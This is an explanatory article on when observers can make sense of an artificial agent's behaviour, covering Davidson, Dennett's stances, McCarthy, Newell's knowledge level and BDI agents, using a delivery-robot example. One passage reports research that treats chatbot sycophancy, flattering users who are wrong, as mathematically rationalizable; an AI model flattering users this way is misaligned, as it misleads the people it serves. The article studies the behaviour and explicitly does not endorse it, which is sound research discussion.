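# Rationalizability in AI: when people can make sense of what an artificial agent does

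## What it means to make sense of an agent's behaviour

An artificial agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Its behaviour is rationalizable when an observer can find beliefs, goals and options that make it sensible. People interpret one another this way all the time. When a driver slows down near a crossing, onlookers suppose that she saw a pedestrian and did not want to hit him. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have each studied this kind of sense-making, largely in their own terms, and it applies to machines as readily as to people.

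Suppose a delivery robot has two routes from its depot to an office. The short route takes 10 minutes when clear and 30 when blocked. The long route always takes 16. One morning the robot takes the long route, and an observer wonders whether that was a mistake.

Suppose a robot takes a 16-minute route instead of a shorter one that takes 10 minutes when clear and 30 when blocked. If p is the probability that the short route is blocked, its expected time, the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 10(1 − p) + 30p, or 10 + 20p minutes. The long route is therefore better when p exceeds 0.3. An observer who seldom sees a blockage assumes that p is 0.1. She expects the short route to take 12 minutes, so the robot appears to have wasted four. But the robot believes that p is 0.5, if only in the sense that its route planner uses that number. On that estimate, the short route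 takes 20 minutes on average, so the detour saves four and is the right choice. The observer can make sense of the detour without accepting the robot's estimate, which may be wrong.

The observer's verdict depends on the behaviour itself, her model of the robot and the standard of rationality she applies, and a change in any of them can reverse it. A single detour fits a belief that the road is often blocked, but a detour taken while the robot's camera shows an empty road does not. Her model covers what she assumes about the robot's beliefs, goals, abilities and surroundings. She could therefore keep p at 0.1 and still find the detour sensible if she learned that the office closes in 20 minutes, because the short route would miss the deadline one time in ten and the long route never would. Expected time is also only one possible standard. A robot that guards against the worst case compares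 16 minutes on the long route with 30 on a blocked short route, and takes the long route whenever a blockage is possible. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed the AI field in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and found "no unified definition of what constitutes a rational agent".

An observer who can choose beliefs and goals freely can make any behaviour seem sensible. If the robot drives into a pond, the observer can say it wanted to be there. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) formalise this problem in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* using a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to how good each result is. If that rule may depend on everything the agent observes, it can assign 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to every alternative. Any pattern of action then counts as sensible, even if the agent has no beliefs. They prevent this by letting utility depend only on the action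 and the true state of the world, so that what the agent observes can affect its choice only through its beliefs. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes an even emptier case, in which a system's utility is constant. Every option then ties for best, so anything counts as an agent and the description predicts nothing. The word "sensible" in the definition therefore has to exclude something. At a minimum, the beliefs and goals that explain today's detour should also bear on what the robot does tomorrow.

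### Four properties that people confuse

Behaviour is rational when it meets a stated standard of good choice, whether or not observers understand it. It is rationalizable when people can make sense of it. Behaviour can also come with a stated reason, or be produced by a mechanism that somebody understands. These four properties are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

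Behaviour that is rational but makes no sense to an observer is common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Such programs take some actions at random, because a program that only repeats what has worked so far will miss anything better. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite this as behaviour that appears irrational but serves to maximise reward. Suppose the delivery robot turns down a side street at random to learn whether doing so works better. A passer-by can see no errand that the turn serves, hears no reason for it and knows nothing about the software. Because rationalizability depends on what the observer is in a position to know, this is the least stable of the four cases. The passer-by could make sense of the turn given one more fact, that the robot is still learning.

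*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) gives a good example of behaviour that is only rationalizable. An infant crawls to a drop and pulls back. An adult in the room will readily make sense of this by supposing that the infant believes heights are dangerous and wants not to fall. According to Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, the infant has neither the belief nor the desire and pulls back by instinct alone. He holds that a rational agent begins with beliefs and desires and deduces the best action from them, so by his standard the act is not rational, though it would be by a standard based only on the outcome. The adult can make sense of the act without being given a reason by the infant or knowing anything about its nervous system.

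People can give reasons for choices they never made. Cushman describes an experiment in which researchers tricked participants into believing they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations. Those who thought they had picked Greece came to like Greece more. He notes that people can also justify such choices in elaborate detail.

Finally, imagine that a short circuit locks one of the delivery robot's wheels and it turns in circles on the depot floor. The engineer who finds the fault understands the mechanism completely. But circling serves no plausible goal, the robot displays no message, and the behaviour is bad by any standard concerned with delivering parcels.

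### Where the word comes from

In his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the American philosopher Donald Davidson used "rationalization" to mean the explanation of an action by the agent's own reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he took such a reason to consist of a belief and a desire or some other favourable attitude. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that the switch will turn it on. The same movement alerts a prowler outside, but she did not alert him intentionally, because she did not know he was there.

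Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. The prevailing view, which drew on Wittgenstein, was that a reason explains an action by placing it in a larger pattern of rational behaviour, and that causes are a separate subject. Davidson objected that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform it, without that being why he performed it (quoted in Speaks's 2004 lecture notes, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). For example, the robot might put p at 0.5 but take the long route only because a line of code forbids it to cross tram tracks. Its belief about blockages then fits the detour perfectly but doesn't explain it, because the belief didn't cause it.

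Even when a fitting reason causes what someone does, they may not have done it intentionally. Davidson later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire match the act and cause it, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson never claimed to have given a complete set of conditions, and it is hard to say what it takes for a reason to cause an action "in the right way".

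Behaviour is rationalizable if some beliefs and goals would make it sensible, whether or not they produced it. Davidson's "rationalization" is a stronger notion because it requires that the beliefs and goals caused the action. In this respect, rationalizability is closer to the view he was attacking.

Psychologists use "rationalization" more suspiciously than Davidson does. Cushman defines it as acting first and then concocting the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. When the reason someone gives after acting did not produce the action, the more exact term is post-hoc rationalization. Cushman argues that the habit is useful because instincts and social norms carry useful information, and inventing reasons for the behaviour they cause makes that information available to later reasoning. For example, an infant who instinctively avoids heights and concludes that they are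 dangerous has learned something true.

Economists are interested in patterns of choice more than in motives. They call a set of choices rationalizable if a single preference ranking or utility function makes every choice the best option available. Suppose the robot picks the river path when the high street and the alley are also open, but picks the high street when only that and the river path are open. No ranking without ties fits both choices. When a ranking does fit, economists need not assume that the chooser consulted it.

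In game theory, where the result depends on what other players do, a strategy is rationalizable when it is the best reply to some reasonable belief about those players. "Reasonable" here means roughly that the belief treats them as rational too. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, developed the notion independently. Bernheim held that rationality under ignorance means making a choice that a consistent set of beliefs can justify, whether or not it proves best in hindsight. This also applies to the robot, although it is uncertain about roadworks rather than other players. If the short route happens to be clear one morning, the robot arrives six minutes later than it could have, but that alone does not make the detour a mistake.

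AI research has no standard definition of rationalizability, and researchers choose the sense that suits their problem. Yamin and colleagues ask whether a language model's decisions could have come from a nearly rational agent that actually held the probabilities the model reports. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, take their definition from game theory. They call an action rationalizable if it is optimal under beliefs that the agent could learn from the results of its own actions, even when none of the world models available to it is correct. They apply this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. If a system cannot tell approval from accuracy, the approval it gets for flattery confirms its faulty model. They conclude that such behaviour is "mathematically rationalizable" and not simply an error.

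That definition does not refer to an observer, and it does not make flattery acceptable. The experiments in *Epistemic Traps* test whether the predicted patterns appear in six families of models. A match would show that chatbots behave as such an agent would, but not that they flatter for this reason. Davidson's requirement that an agent act because of the reason applies here as much as it does to the delivery robot.

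The related noun "rationalization" has a separate use in AI. *Rationalization* (2017) describes a neural network that translates a machine's states and actions into the explanation a person would probably give if they were in control. The explanation should offer some insight into what the machine is doing, but it need not reflect how the machine reached its decision.

### What an observer gains from it

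*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) points out that people look for beliefs and goals in machines whether or not philosophers conclude that they should, and argues that users need a coherent picture of a system. Their pictures are often wrong. In one experiment in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), people who tried to infer another agent's goal from its behaviour were right only 59% of the time.

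Interpreting the robot correctly helps an observer, first of all, to predict what it will do, though only within limits. Suppose she knows that the robot minimises expected time. She can infer from the detour only that its p is at least 0.3. If a new bridge cuts the long route to 14 minutes, that route is better for any p above 0.2, so she can be confident that the robot will keep using it. If a diversion stretches the long route to 18 minutes, the threshold rises to 0.4. The robot would then switch if its p were 0.35 but not if it were 0.5, and the detour is consistent with both values, so she cannot tell whether it will switch.

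*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI system as weakly predictable in a given situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision because some alternative is better under every world model the system might have. If the system only approximately maximises expected utility, the alternative has to be better by a margin, so the observer can rule out fewer decisions.

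Correcting an agent's behaviour depends even more on finding the right belief or goal. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat each question as a burden on the patient, and the omission looks the same either way. Better calibrated probabilities would help with overconfidence but do little if the agent is trying to avoid burdening the patient. Likewise, live traffic reports would change the route of a robot that overestimates blockages, but not of one that is banned from tram tracks.

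Trust is the hardest of these because it extends to situations nobody has observed yet. Someone who believes that the robot is avoiding delays will give it an urgent parcel. But if the robot is following the ban instead, it may make a 40-minute loop to avoid the tracks when the long route floods.

An observer can do all this without looking inside the machine, and looking inside would answer a different question. The entry on rationality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science holds that intelligent behaviour, in an animal or an AI system, needs one explanation of why it is intelligent and another of how the system achieves it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) draws a related contrast between intentional explanations, which present an agent as making intelligible choices among possible actions, and purely physical ones, which would treat people the way science treats planets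 or the diffusion of heat. A full record of the voltages in the robot's circuits would account for its left turn at the depot gate, but would not by itself show that the turn saved four minutes on the robot's estimate.

Many commercial language models are closed to outsiders, who can study only their inputs and outputs. Yamin and colleagues designed their tests for that situation. They add that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, often needs labelled examples from outside, so its output is hard to interpret as the model's own belief. They regard behavioural tests and methods for reading internals as complementary. In the tram-track example, an engineer can find the ban in a minute by reading the robot's code, while an observer could watch its detours for a month and still believe it was avoiding roadworks.

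## Describing a machine by what it knows and wants

An engineer with the delivery robot's code open may still say that the robot "thinks the short route is blocked". In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the American computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) wrote that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine that it would give about a person. He considered it useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair or improve it.

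McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat. It turns the heating off when the room is a degree too warm, turns it on when the room is a degree too cold, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about whether the heating is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it believes. The thermostat also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because those words belong to the language of the person describing it.

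McCarthy admits that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. He chose the example partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy, and partly because a simple machine makes it clear what the ascription involves. Ascribing beliefs still has a modest benefit, because the same beliefs and goal describe all thermostats, even though they measure temperature in different ways.

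Describing a machine this way is more useful when something breaks. The upstairs of McCarthy's house was once too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. Each of these three explanations would have called for a different repair.

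Ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is easiest when people understand the machine well and most useful when they understand it badly. But McCarthy argues that it helps even someone who has a program's complete listing. She usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and a simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly. No finite number of simulations would establish a general statement about the program's behaviour. Suppose a shared computer won't run someone's program. Perhaps the system believes that he doesn't want to run it or that he has used up his quota. He can often test both explanations while knowing very little about how the system works.

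McCarthy proposes tests for a whole set of ascriptions at once, to keep people from ascribing whatever they like. He writes B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. Under a good B, the machine believes the obvious consequences of its beliefs, and its beliefs are fairly consistent and change reasonably as observations come in. The machine should also do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two versions of B account equally well for its behaviour, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so no beliefs are ascribed to stones. McCarthy calls this a second-order definition because it gives criteria for ascriptions of belief rather than defining belief directly.

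These tests help limit what counts as "sensible". By McCarthy's standard, an observer who explains a month of the robot's detours with a single belief about roadworks does better than one who invents a new desire for every turn, even though the second observer can also explain everything the robot has done.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

In *Brainstorms* (1981), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett asks what people do when they predict a machine's behavior from what it knows and wants. His main example, from a 1971 paper, is a chess-playing computer. Suppose its opponent leaves her queen where the computer's bishop can take it, and an onlooker wants to predict the computer's next move.

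From what Dennett calls the physical stance, the onlooker would record the state of every circuit and apply the laws of physics. This works in principle for any object, but a computer has far too many parts for it to be practical. From the design stance, she ignores the circuits and works through the program's instructions. The program might list the legal moves, score the positions that each could lead to several moves later, and play the move with the best score. Her prediction now depends on the machine working as its designers intended.

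From the intentional stance, she ignores the program as well and treats the computer as a rational player. She decides what it ought to believe in its situation (the rules of chess and the position of the pieces) and what it ought to want (to win). Then she works out which move would best serve that goal given those beliefs, and predicts that the bishop will take the queen. This takes her a few seconds and would work equally well for a different program on different hardware.

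Predicting this quickly requires another assumption, that the program is good at chess. If the queen is bait and taking it loses the game nine moves later, a rational player would leave it alone, but a program that looks only six moves ahead will take it. The onlooker can predict that blunder from the design stance if she knows how far ahead the program looks. If the computer makes no move because a chip has overheated, she needs the physical stance. Dennett saw the choice between stances as practical. In 1971, he already thought the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move.

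Dennett also recalls a programmer complaining that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This description is useful to an opponent, who can expect to chase the queen around the board. Yet no line of the program contains that rule or anything like it. The habit results from many other instructions working together.

McCarthy agreed with Dennett about why people ascribe beliefs to machines, but thought Dennett credited chess programs with too many. In McCarthy's view, the programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, which explained many of their weaknesses. No program could represent the thought that Black has a weak pawn and White might cramp Black's position by attacking it. Saying that a program thinks it should get its queen out early helps an opponent, but the program cannot reason from that rule or reconsider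 it, because it cannot represent the rule.

Even if the program contains no such rule, its belief may be more than a convenient fiction. Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every detail. The description may contain errors, as long as it and the corrections together are still shorter than that list.

Suppose an observer has the traffic forecast for each of 1,000 mornings and wants to record which route the delivery robot took. A plain list takes one bit per morning, or 1,000 bits. She could instead write "long route if forecast > 0.3", which is what a robot that trusts the forecast and wants to save time would do. At eight bits per character, this rule takes 224 bits. If it is wrong on 40 mornings, she can list those at 10 bits each, for a total of 624 bits. If it is wrong on 100 mornings, the corrections alone take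 1,000 bits, so the rule saves nothing.

Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off, and its next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. An off cell turns on if exactly three neighbours are on, and an on cell stays on if two or three are. The grid has no other rules, yet some arrangements of cells work as computers, so one of them could play chess. Anyone who recognises it as a chess player can predict roughly what it will do by looking for a good move, instead of updating a vast number of cells over and over. The prediction may be wrong, but it takes so much less computation that Dennett counts the chess-playing pattern as real.

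McCarthy had used the same grid 12 years earlier. He imagined robots that were made of Life cells and knew the rules of their world and its starting state. They still couldn't predict one another by simulation, because a simulation inside the grid always runs slower than the grid itself. No shortcut could work for every arrangement either, because a robot could use it to predict its own future and then do something else. McCarthy claimed, without proof, that such robots would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to one another.

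### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University turned this way of talking into a technical proposal in *The Knowledge Level* (1980), the first presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He began with the levels at which engineers already describe computers, such as voltages in circuits, bits in logic and symbols in programs. Engineers can work at one level without knowing the details of those below, and can build each level out of the one beneath it. Newell proposed that another level, the knowledge level, lies directly above the program, or symbol, level.

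At the knowledge level, the system is an agent with actions, goals and a body of knowledge. It acts through a physical body, but the description omits the details of that body. Unlike a computer's memory, the agent's knowledge has no format and no size limit, and the agent never forgets any of it. A goal is knowledge of a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about. Newell's law of behaviour, the principle of rationality, is that an agent will select an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals.

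Suppose the delivery robot has to reach the office within 20 minutes and has just received a message that the short route is blocked. It knows that the short route will now take 30 minutes and the long one 16. Only the long route meets its goal, so an observer who knows all this can predict the detour without knowing how the robot stores or searches its map.

If the short route is clear, both routes meet the deadline, and the principle does not favour one merely for being faster. Under Newell's auxiliary principle for this case, the equipotence of acceptable actions, the agent "selects" both, meaning that it puts both on a list of candidates. The observer can predict only that the robot will take one of the two.

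Under another auxiliary principle, an agent with several goals selects only the actions that serve all of them, if there are any. A robot that also wants to save battery power will take the short route, which meets the deadline and uses less power. If the robot also has to collect letters from a post room on the long route, no route serves every goal, and the observer has to know which goal the robot prefers. Newell allows goals to include such preferences. For actions with uncertain results, he points to expected values and to minimising the greatest possible loss, the same two standards that can justify the robot's detour when it does not know whether the short route is clear.

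Newell didn't think that any list of extra principles would settle every case. His example is Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man must open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a woman he will have to marry. The princess who loves him knows what is behind each door and signals which one to open. She doesn't want him to die or to marry her rival, and the story ends without revealing which door she chose. A complete account of her knowledge and goals would not reveal it either, and in Newell's view "the dilemma belongs to the princess", not to the scientist describing her.

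A theorist could avoid the problem by giving the princess a complete set of preferences that determines her action in every situation. Newell says that this gives up the project, because the preferences then determine the choice directly and knowledge no longer connects actions to goals. A similar objection applies to a utility function that rewards the robot for whatever it happened to do.

The symbol level covers what the knowledge level leaves out. Newell matches the parts of the two levels roughly as follows, with the robot added as an example.

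| Knowledge level | Symbol level | In the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The whole symbol system | All the software that runs the robot |
| Actions | Programs connected to sensors and motors | Steering and driving routines |
| Knowledge | Data structures and the processes that use them | The map, the blockage message and the code that reads them |
| Goals | More data structures and processes | The address and the deadline |
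| Principle of rationality | The whole process of problem solving | The search for a route |

At the knowledge level, we can rationalize the detour by saying that the robot went the long way because it knew the short route was blocked and wanted to arrive within 20 minutes. The symbol-level explanation of how the detour came about is that the message changed an entry in the map, and a search routine then added up travel times and returned a list of turns.

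Knowledge doesn't correspond exactly to any of the data in a program. A chess player who knows a position can answer endless questions about it, such as whether the queen can take a pawn, and whether it still could if the bishop moved. No finite list contains all the answers, so a program has to work them out as it needs them. Newell therefore defines a representation as knowledge plus access to it. The knowledge level ignores the time that access takes.

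### When a machine cannot work out what it knows

Suppose the delivery robot must deliver 20 parcels to 20 addresses before its shift ends. Its map contains every travel time, and only a few of the possible sequences of stops are fast enough. The map and the rules of arithmetic imply which sequences those are. At the knowledge level, the robot therefore knows them, and an observer should predict that it will finish on time.

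But there are about 2.4 billion billion orders in which to visit 20 addresses. A program that checked a billion every second would need 77 years to get through them all. If the robot has a minute to plan, it will probably set off on a bad route and finish late. A better program that builds long routes out of the best shorter ones would need only about 400 million steps, which takes less than a second at the same speed. The two programs have the same map and the same goal, so their descriptions at the knowledge level are identical, even though only the better one lets the robot finish on time.

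An observer limited to the knowledge level would misread the late robot. She can explain its lateness only by what it knows and wants, so she would conclude that it had a faulty map or didn't care about the deadline. Someone who believed her might replace the map, which wouldn't help.

The same distinction applies to learning. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* separates programs that only become more efficient from programs whose knowledge-level description changes over time. Switching the robot to the better planner would only make it more efficient, while discovering that a bridge has closed would change what it knows.

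Newell acknowledged that "radical incompleteness characterizes the knowledge level", meaning that entire ranges of behaviour may make sense only at the symbol level. His theory implies that agents know everything that follows from what they know, but philosophers had found counterexamples long before. For example, people who have only briefly studied a new set of axioms do not know all its consequences. The theory is also poor at predicting whether someone will remember a telephone number she has just looked up, but it does well at predicting that she can find her own bedroom, or add a column of figures if she knows arithmetic.

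Newell conceded that calling a theory an approximation can be a way to dodge any difficulty. He replied that AI also had a theory of the symbol level, which explained how agents search for solutions and therefore why they sometimes fail to find them. That theory helps an engineer who can study the robot's planner, but not a passer-by. Newell noted that ordinary people roughly mix the two levels, allowing for forgetting and expecting less of someone in a hurry. The observer could likewise say that the robot had the right map but too little time to plan. Later theorists built limits on computation into the definition of rationality.

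### Are the beliefs in the machine?

Newell held that the knowledge level is as real as anything else. He argued that people can't apply a system level to whatever they like. An engineer can't describe an arbitrary electronic circuit in terms of logic, because most circuits don't work that way. Whether a machine has a knowledge level is likewise a scientific question, and the answer may be no. Newell thought that he and Dennett had the same class of systems in mind, but that Dennett placed the levels in the observer's view of the system.

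He wrote before *Real Patterns*, in which Dennett moved closer to him. If a rule shortens the record of the robot's routes, it does so whether or not anyone has noticed. But Dennett still allows that two people may see different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there may be no further fact about which of them is right. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far this commits Dennett to the reality of beliefs, and proposes a stricter test: a physical system really has a pattern if a short program can translate its states into that pattern. If the translation needed a separate entry for every voltage in the robot's circuits, the interpreter would be supplying the pattern.

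McCarthy's position lies between the other two. He wanted to define beliefs in terms of a machine's states, but thought the definition would make sense only within an approximate theory of the machine. In his view, a machine can have beliefs without storing anything that looks like a sentence. He expected good ascriptions to agree, just as a cryptogram almost never has two different solutions unless the message is very short. Where they disagreed, he counted only what all the reasonably good ones shared as beliefs. Since the robot's detours fit many estimates of the blockage probability, an observer with no other evidence should say only that the robot thinks a blockage is likely enough to justify the long route.

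These differences affect how people may explain the choice of the robot that takes the long route only because of the tram-track ban. According to Newell, when AI researchers say that a program acted because it knew something, they mean that some structure in the program held that knowledge and helped select the action. This rules out roadworks as the explanation, as does Davidson's requirement that a reason cause the action. An observer who relies only on the intentional stance has no reason to drop the roadworks explanation until it leads to a wrong prediction.

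### Building machines that fit the description

List uses Dennett's idea but interprets it more as Newell might. If we can successfully explain a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it, List takes this as evidence that the system is an agent, not as what makes it one. He compares this to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but does not give her the ability.

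List concludes from this that the demand for explainable AI is a reason to build systems with stable states that work like beliefs and goals. People who want an AI system explained usually ask why it did one thing and not another, such as why a self-driving car went through a junction when it could have stopped. A description of the underlying algorithm rarely gives them an answer they can follow, but an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals does, because it presents the action as a choice among options. McCarthy had observed that such a description is likely to be close to what a program's designer had in mind anyway.

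These states must also control what the system does. List's test is whether the action would disappear without the state, and whether it would still occur with the state in similar circumstances. A robot that avoids roadworks passes if it returns to the short route once its blockage estimate falls, and keeps taking the long one on other mornings when the estimate is high. The robot with the tram-track ban may have a stable estimate of blockages, but it fails because it would still take the long route if an engineer set that estimate to zero.

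List offers a reason to build such systems but no method, and he does not show that they would perform as well as others. He notes that language models may answer the same question differently when users phrase it differently, which counts against their having stable beliefs, though he regards whether they have them as an empirical question. A design that met his conditions would also have the limits Newell described. The robot with 20 parcels could have accurate beliefs and a clear goal that fully controlled its planning, and still come back late because it ran out of time to think.

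## Agents built from beliefs, desires and intentions

A robot with too little time to think can save some by not reopening questions it has already settled. The American philosopher Michael Bratman thought that people do the same. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that intentions have a role of their own and do not reduce to beliefs and desires. A woman may want both to see a film tonight and to stay at home. Once she intends to see the film, she has to work out how to get there, and she turns down a friend who invites her to dinner at the same hour. She also stops weighing up the evening, unless something gives her a reason to reconsider.

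*Cohen and Levesque*, part of a 1994 survey of agent theories, lists seven properties of intention that the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque took from Bratman. For example, agents believe that their intentions are possible, keep track of whether they are succeeding, and tend to try again if they fail. They need not intend every side effect they expect. The delivery robot may expect the long route to wear down its tyres, but if the road is smooth, it won't look for a rougher one.

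Under Newell's principle of rationality, an agent chooses actions from its knowledge and goals alone, so the principle doesn't account for this kind of commitment. Rao and Georgeff (1991) gave intention equal status with belief and desire in a formal logic, then used all three as parts of a working program.

### The control loop

In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain why a program might need beliefs, desires and intentions. Their example is a system that decides the order in which aircraft land. It needs a record of the wind and traffic, which they call its beliefs, because no single reading covers the whole sky. It also needs a record of its objectives, which they call its desires, and it may be unable to satisfy all of them at once.

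The wind can change while the system is still calculating, or after it has started to act. Under classical decision theory, the system would choose again after every change, and could take so long that the wind changed again. An ordinary computer program would carry out its first choice even if that choice no longer made sense. Rao and Georgeff avoid both problems by storing the current choice as a third record, the system's intentions, which the system reconsiders only from time to time. A program that keeps these three records and acts on them is a BDI agent.

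They also show how to derive beliefs, desires and intentions from a decision tree. The delivery robot doesn't know whether the short route is blocked, so there are two possible worlds, each with a probability of 0.5. In both, it can take either route. The probabilities go into its beliefs and the travel times into its desires. Its intentions include only the best course of action. Because the robot can't tell which world it is in, this is the long route in both, even though the short route would be faster in one of them.

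The program is a loop. At the start of each cycle, it reads a queue of events, lists its options and selects some to add to its intentions. If an intention calls for an action now, the program carries out that action. It then collects any new events, drops the desires and intentions that it has fulfilled or that have become impossible, and starts again. The rules for updating the three records keep their contents compatible with one another. These rules also cover revising beliefs and filtering out options that conflict with existing intentions, so neither step has a separate line in the loop.

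Suppose the robot sets off along the long route at 9:00 with a parcel to deliver that morning. At 9:04, a message arrives that a burst pipe has closed the road ahead until the afternoon. The robot then does the following:

1. It adds the message to its queue of events.
2. It replaces its belief that the long route is open with the belief that it is closed until the afternoon.
3. It drops its intention to take the long route, which is now impossible, but keeps its intention to deliver the parcel.
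4. It looks for plans that deal with a closed road and finds three options. It can wait at the barrier, leave the parcel in a locker for tomorrow, or go back and take the short route.
5. It rules out the barrier and the locker because they conflict with delivering the parcel this morning.
6. It adds the short route to its intentions.
7. It turns round.

The robot passes the depot again at 9:08. It estimates that the short route takes 20 minutes on average, so it now expects to arrive at 9:28 instead of 9:16. After handing over the parcel, the robot drops its intention to deliver it.

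Rao and Georgeff admit that the loop in its pure form is not practical. It assumes that the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which no program can compute, and proofs in the logic could take unlimited time. Their working systems therefore store only simple facts about the present. Programmers write the plans in advance, each with an event that triggers it, a condition that has to hold, and a list of steps. Rao (1996) says that builders of BDI systems in general have tended to treat beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures, because reasoning in the full logics is too complex.

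Even simplified, the approach worked on large problems. The landing system, OASIS, ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft, and in 1995 it was being tested on live radar data at Sydney airport. In an air combat simulator, programmers replaced FORTRAN rules with plans of this sort, and the time needed to change a pilot's tactics fell from two months to less than a day.

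### When to give up an intention

An agent that drops its intentions too easily gains little from having them. Cohen and Levesque (1990) proposed a strict rule based on persistent goals. An agent has a persistent goal if it wants something to become true, believes that it isn't true yet, and will not drop the goal until it believes that the goal has been achieved or never will be. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of doing the action right after believing that it is about to do it.

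Requiring the agent to believe it is about to act excludes accidents. Even if Davidson's climber had intended to let go of the rope, his nervous slip would not have carried out that intention, because he didn't believe he was about to let go.

Taken alone, the rule is too strict for a delivery robot. If the customer cancels the order, the parcel is undelivered and delivery is still possible, so the robot would have to carry on. Cohen and Levesque therefore also allow intentions that depend on other beliefs and goals. The robot could then drop the delivery when it no longer believes anyone wants the parcel.

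Rao and Georgeff distinguish agents by what can make them give up a commitment. A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments, so such a robot would ignore the message about the burst pipe and drive on to the barrier. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and can drop its commitments because of them. It would turn round at 9:04, but it would not drop the delivery just because its desires had changed. An open-minded agent can drop a commitment when either its beliefs or its desires change. Rao and Georgeff don't recommend one strategy for every purpose and leave the choice to the designer.

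In OASIS, the agent that schedules landings is single-minded. It keeps to a sequence until it believes that every aircraft has landed in that order, or that the next one can't arrive at its assigned time. If the wind shifts and all the aircraft can still be on time, it keeps the sequence, even though recalculating might find a better one. An observer who expected it to choose the best sequence at every moment might conclude that it hadn't noticed the wind. To make sense of what it does, she must know its commitments as well as its beliefs and desires.

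David Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and an agent scores points by reaching them before they vanish. A bold agent finished its current plan before making another, while a cautious one reconsidered at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured each agent's score as a share of the points it could have won.

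The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed rapidly, the cautious agent tended to do better, because it noticed when a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared. If planning is slow, each reconsideration takes longer, which favours boldness. Other researchers later replicated and extended the experiments, and also found that the value of sticking to a plan depends on the environment.

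The delivery robot faces the same trade-off. If it stopped for 30 seconds at each of 12 junctions to reconsider its route, it would lose six minutes, more than the four it expects to save by taking the long route. Rao and Georgeff concluded from the Tileworld results that an agent can reconsider less often and still strike a good balance, provided it can tell at once when something important may have changed. The message about the burst pipe is easy to recognise as important, but a slow build-up of traffic might be harder to recognise.

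### Explanations from the agent's own records

A worker at the depot sees the robot drive past the gate it left eight minutes earlier, still carrying its parcel. It looks lost. If it is a BDI agent, she doesn't have to guess what it believes and wants. According to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), such an agent typically logs its past mental states and actions. When someone asks for an explanation, an algorithm searches the log and selects the beliefs and goals to report. Here, the robot turned round because it believed the long route was closed and had the goal of delivering the parcel that morning.

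The belief and the goal also caused the turn. Without the belief, the robot would have driven on, and without the goal, it could have waited at the barrier. The explanation therefore meets Davidson's requirement that a reason cause the action it explains. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) include a similar requirement in their definition of agency, that an observer must be able to explain a system's action as caused by its mental states and its understanding of the world. Their agents store probabilities and preferences instead of BDI plans, but an observer can trace a decision through these in much the same way.

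Rao and Georgeff point out that a system can fit a description in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions without storing them separately. They chose to store them separately partly because this helps when the system has to communicate with people.

A log contains far more than users want to know, so researchers have asked them which parts to report. In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (2010), Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer studied virtual characters like those used in training, where trainees learn more if they understand why the characters act as they do. They wrote four algorithms that generated different explanations from a character's beliefs and goals, and asked 20 trainees which explanations they found most useful.

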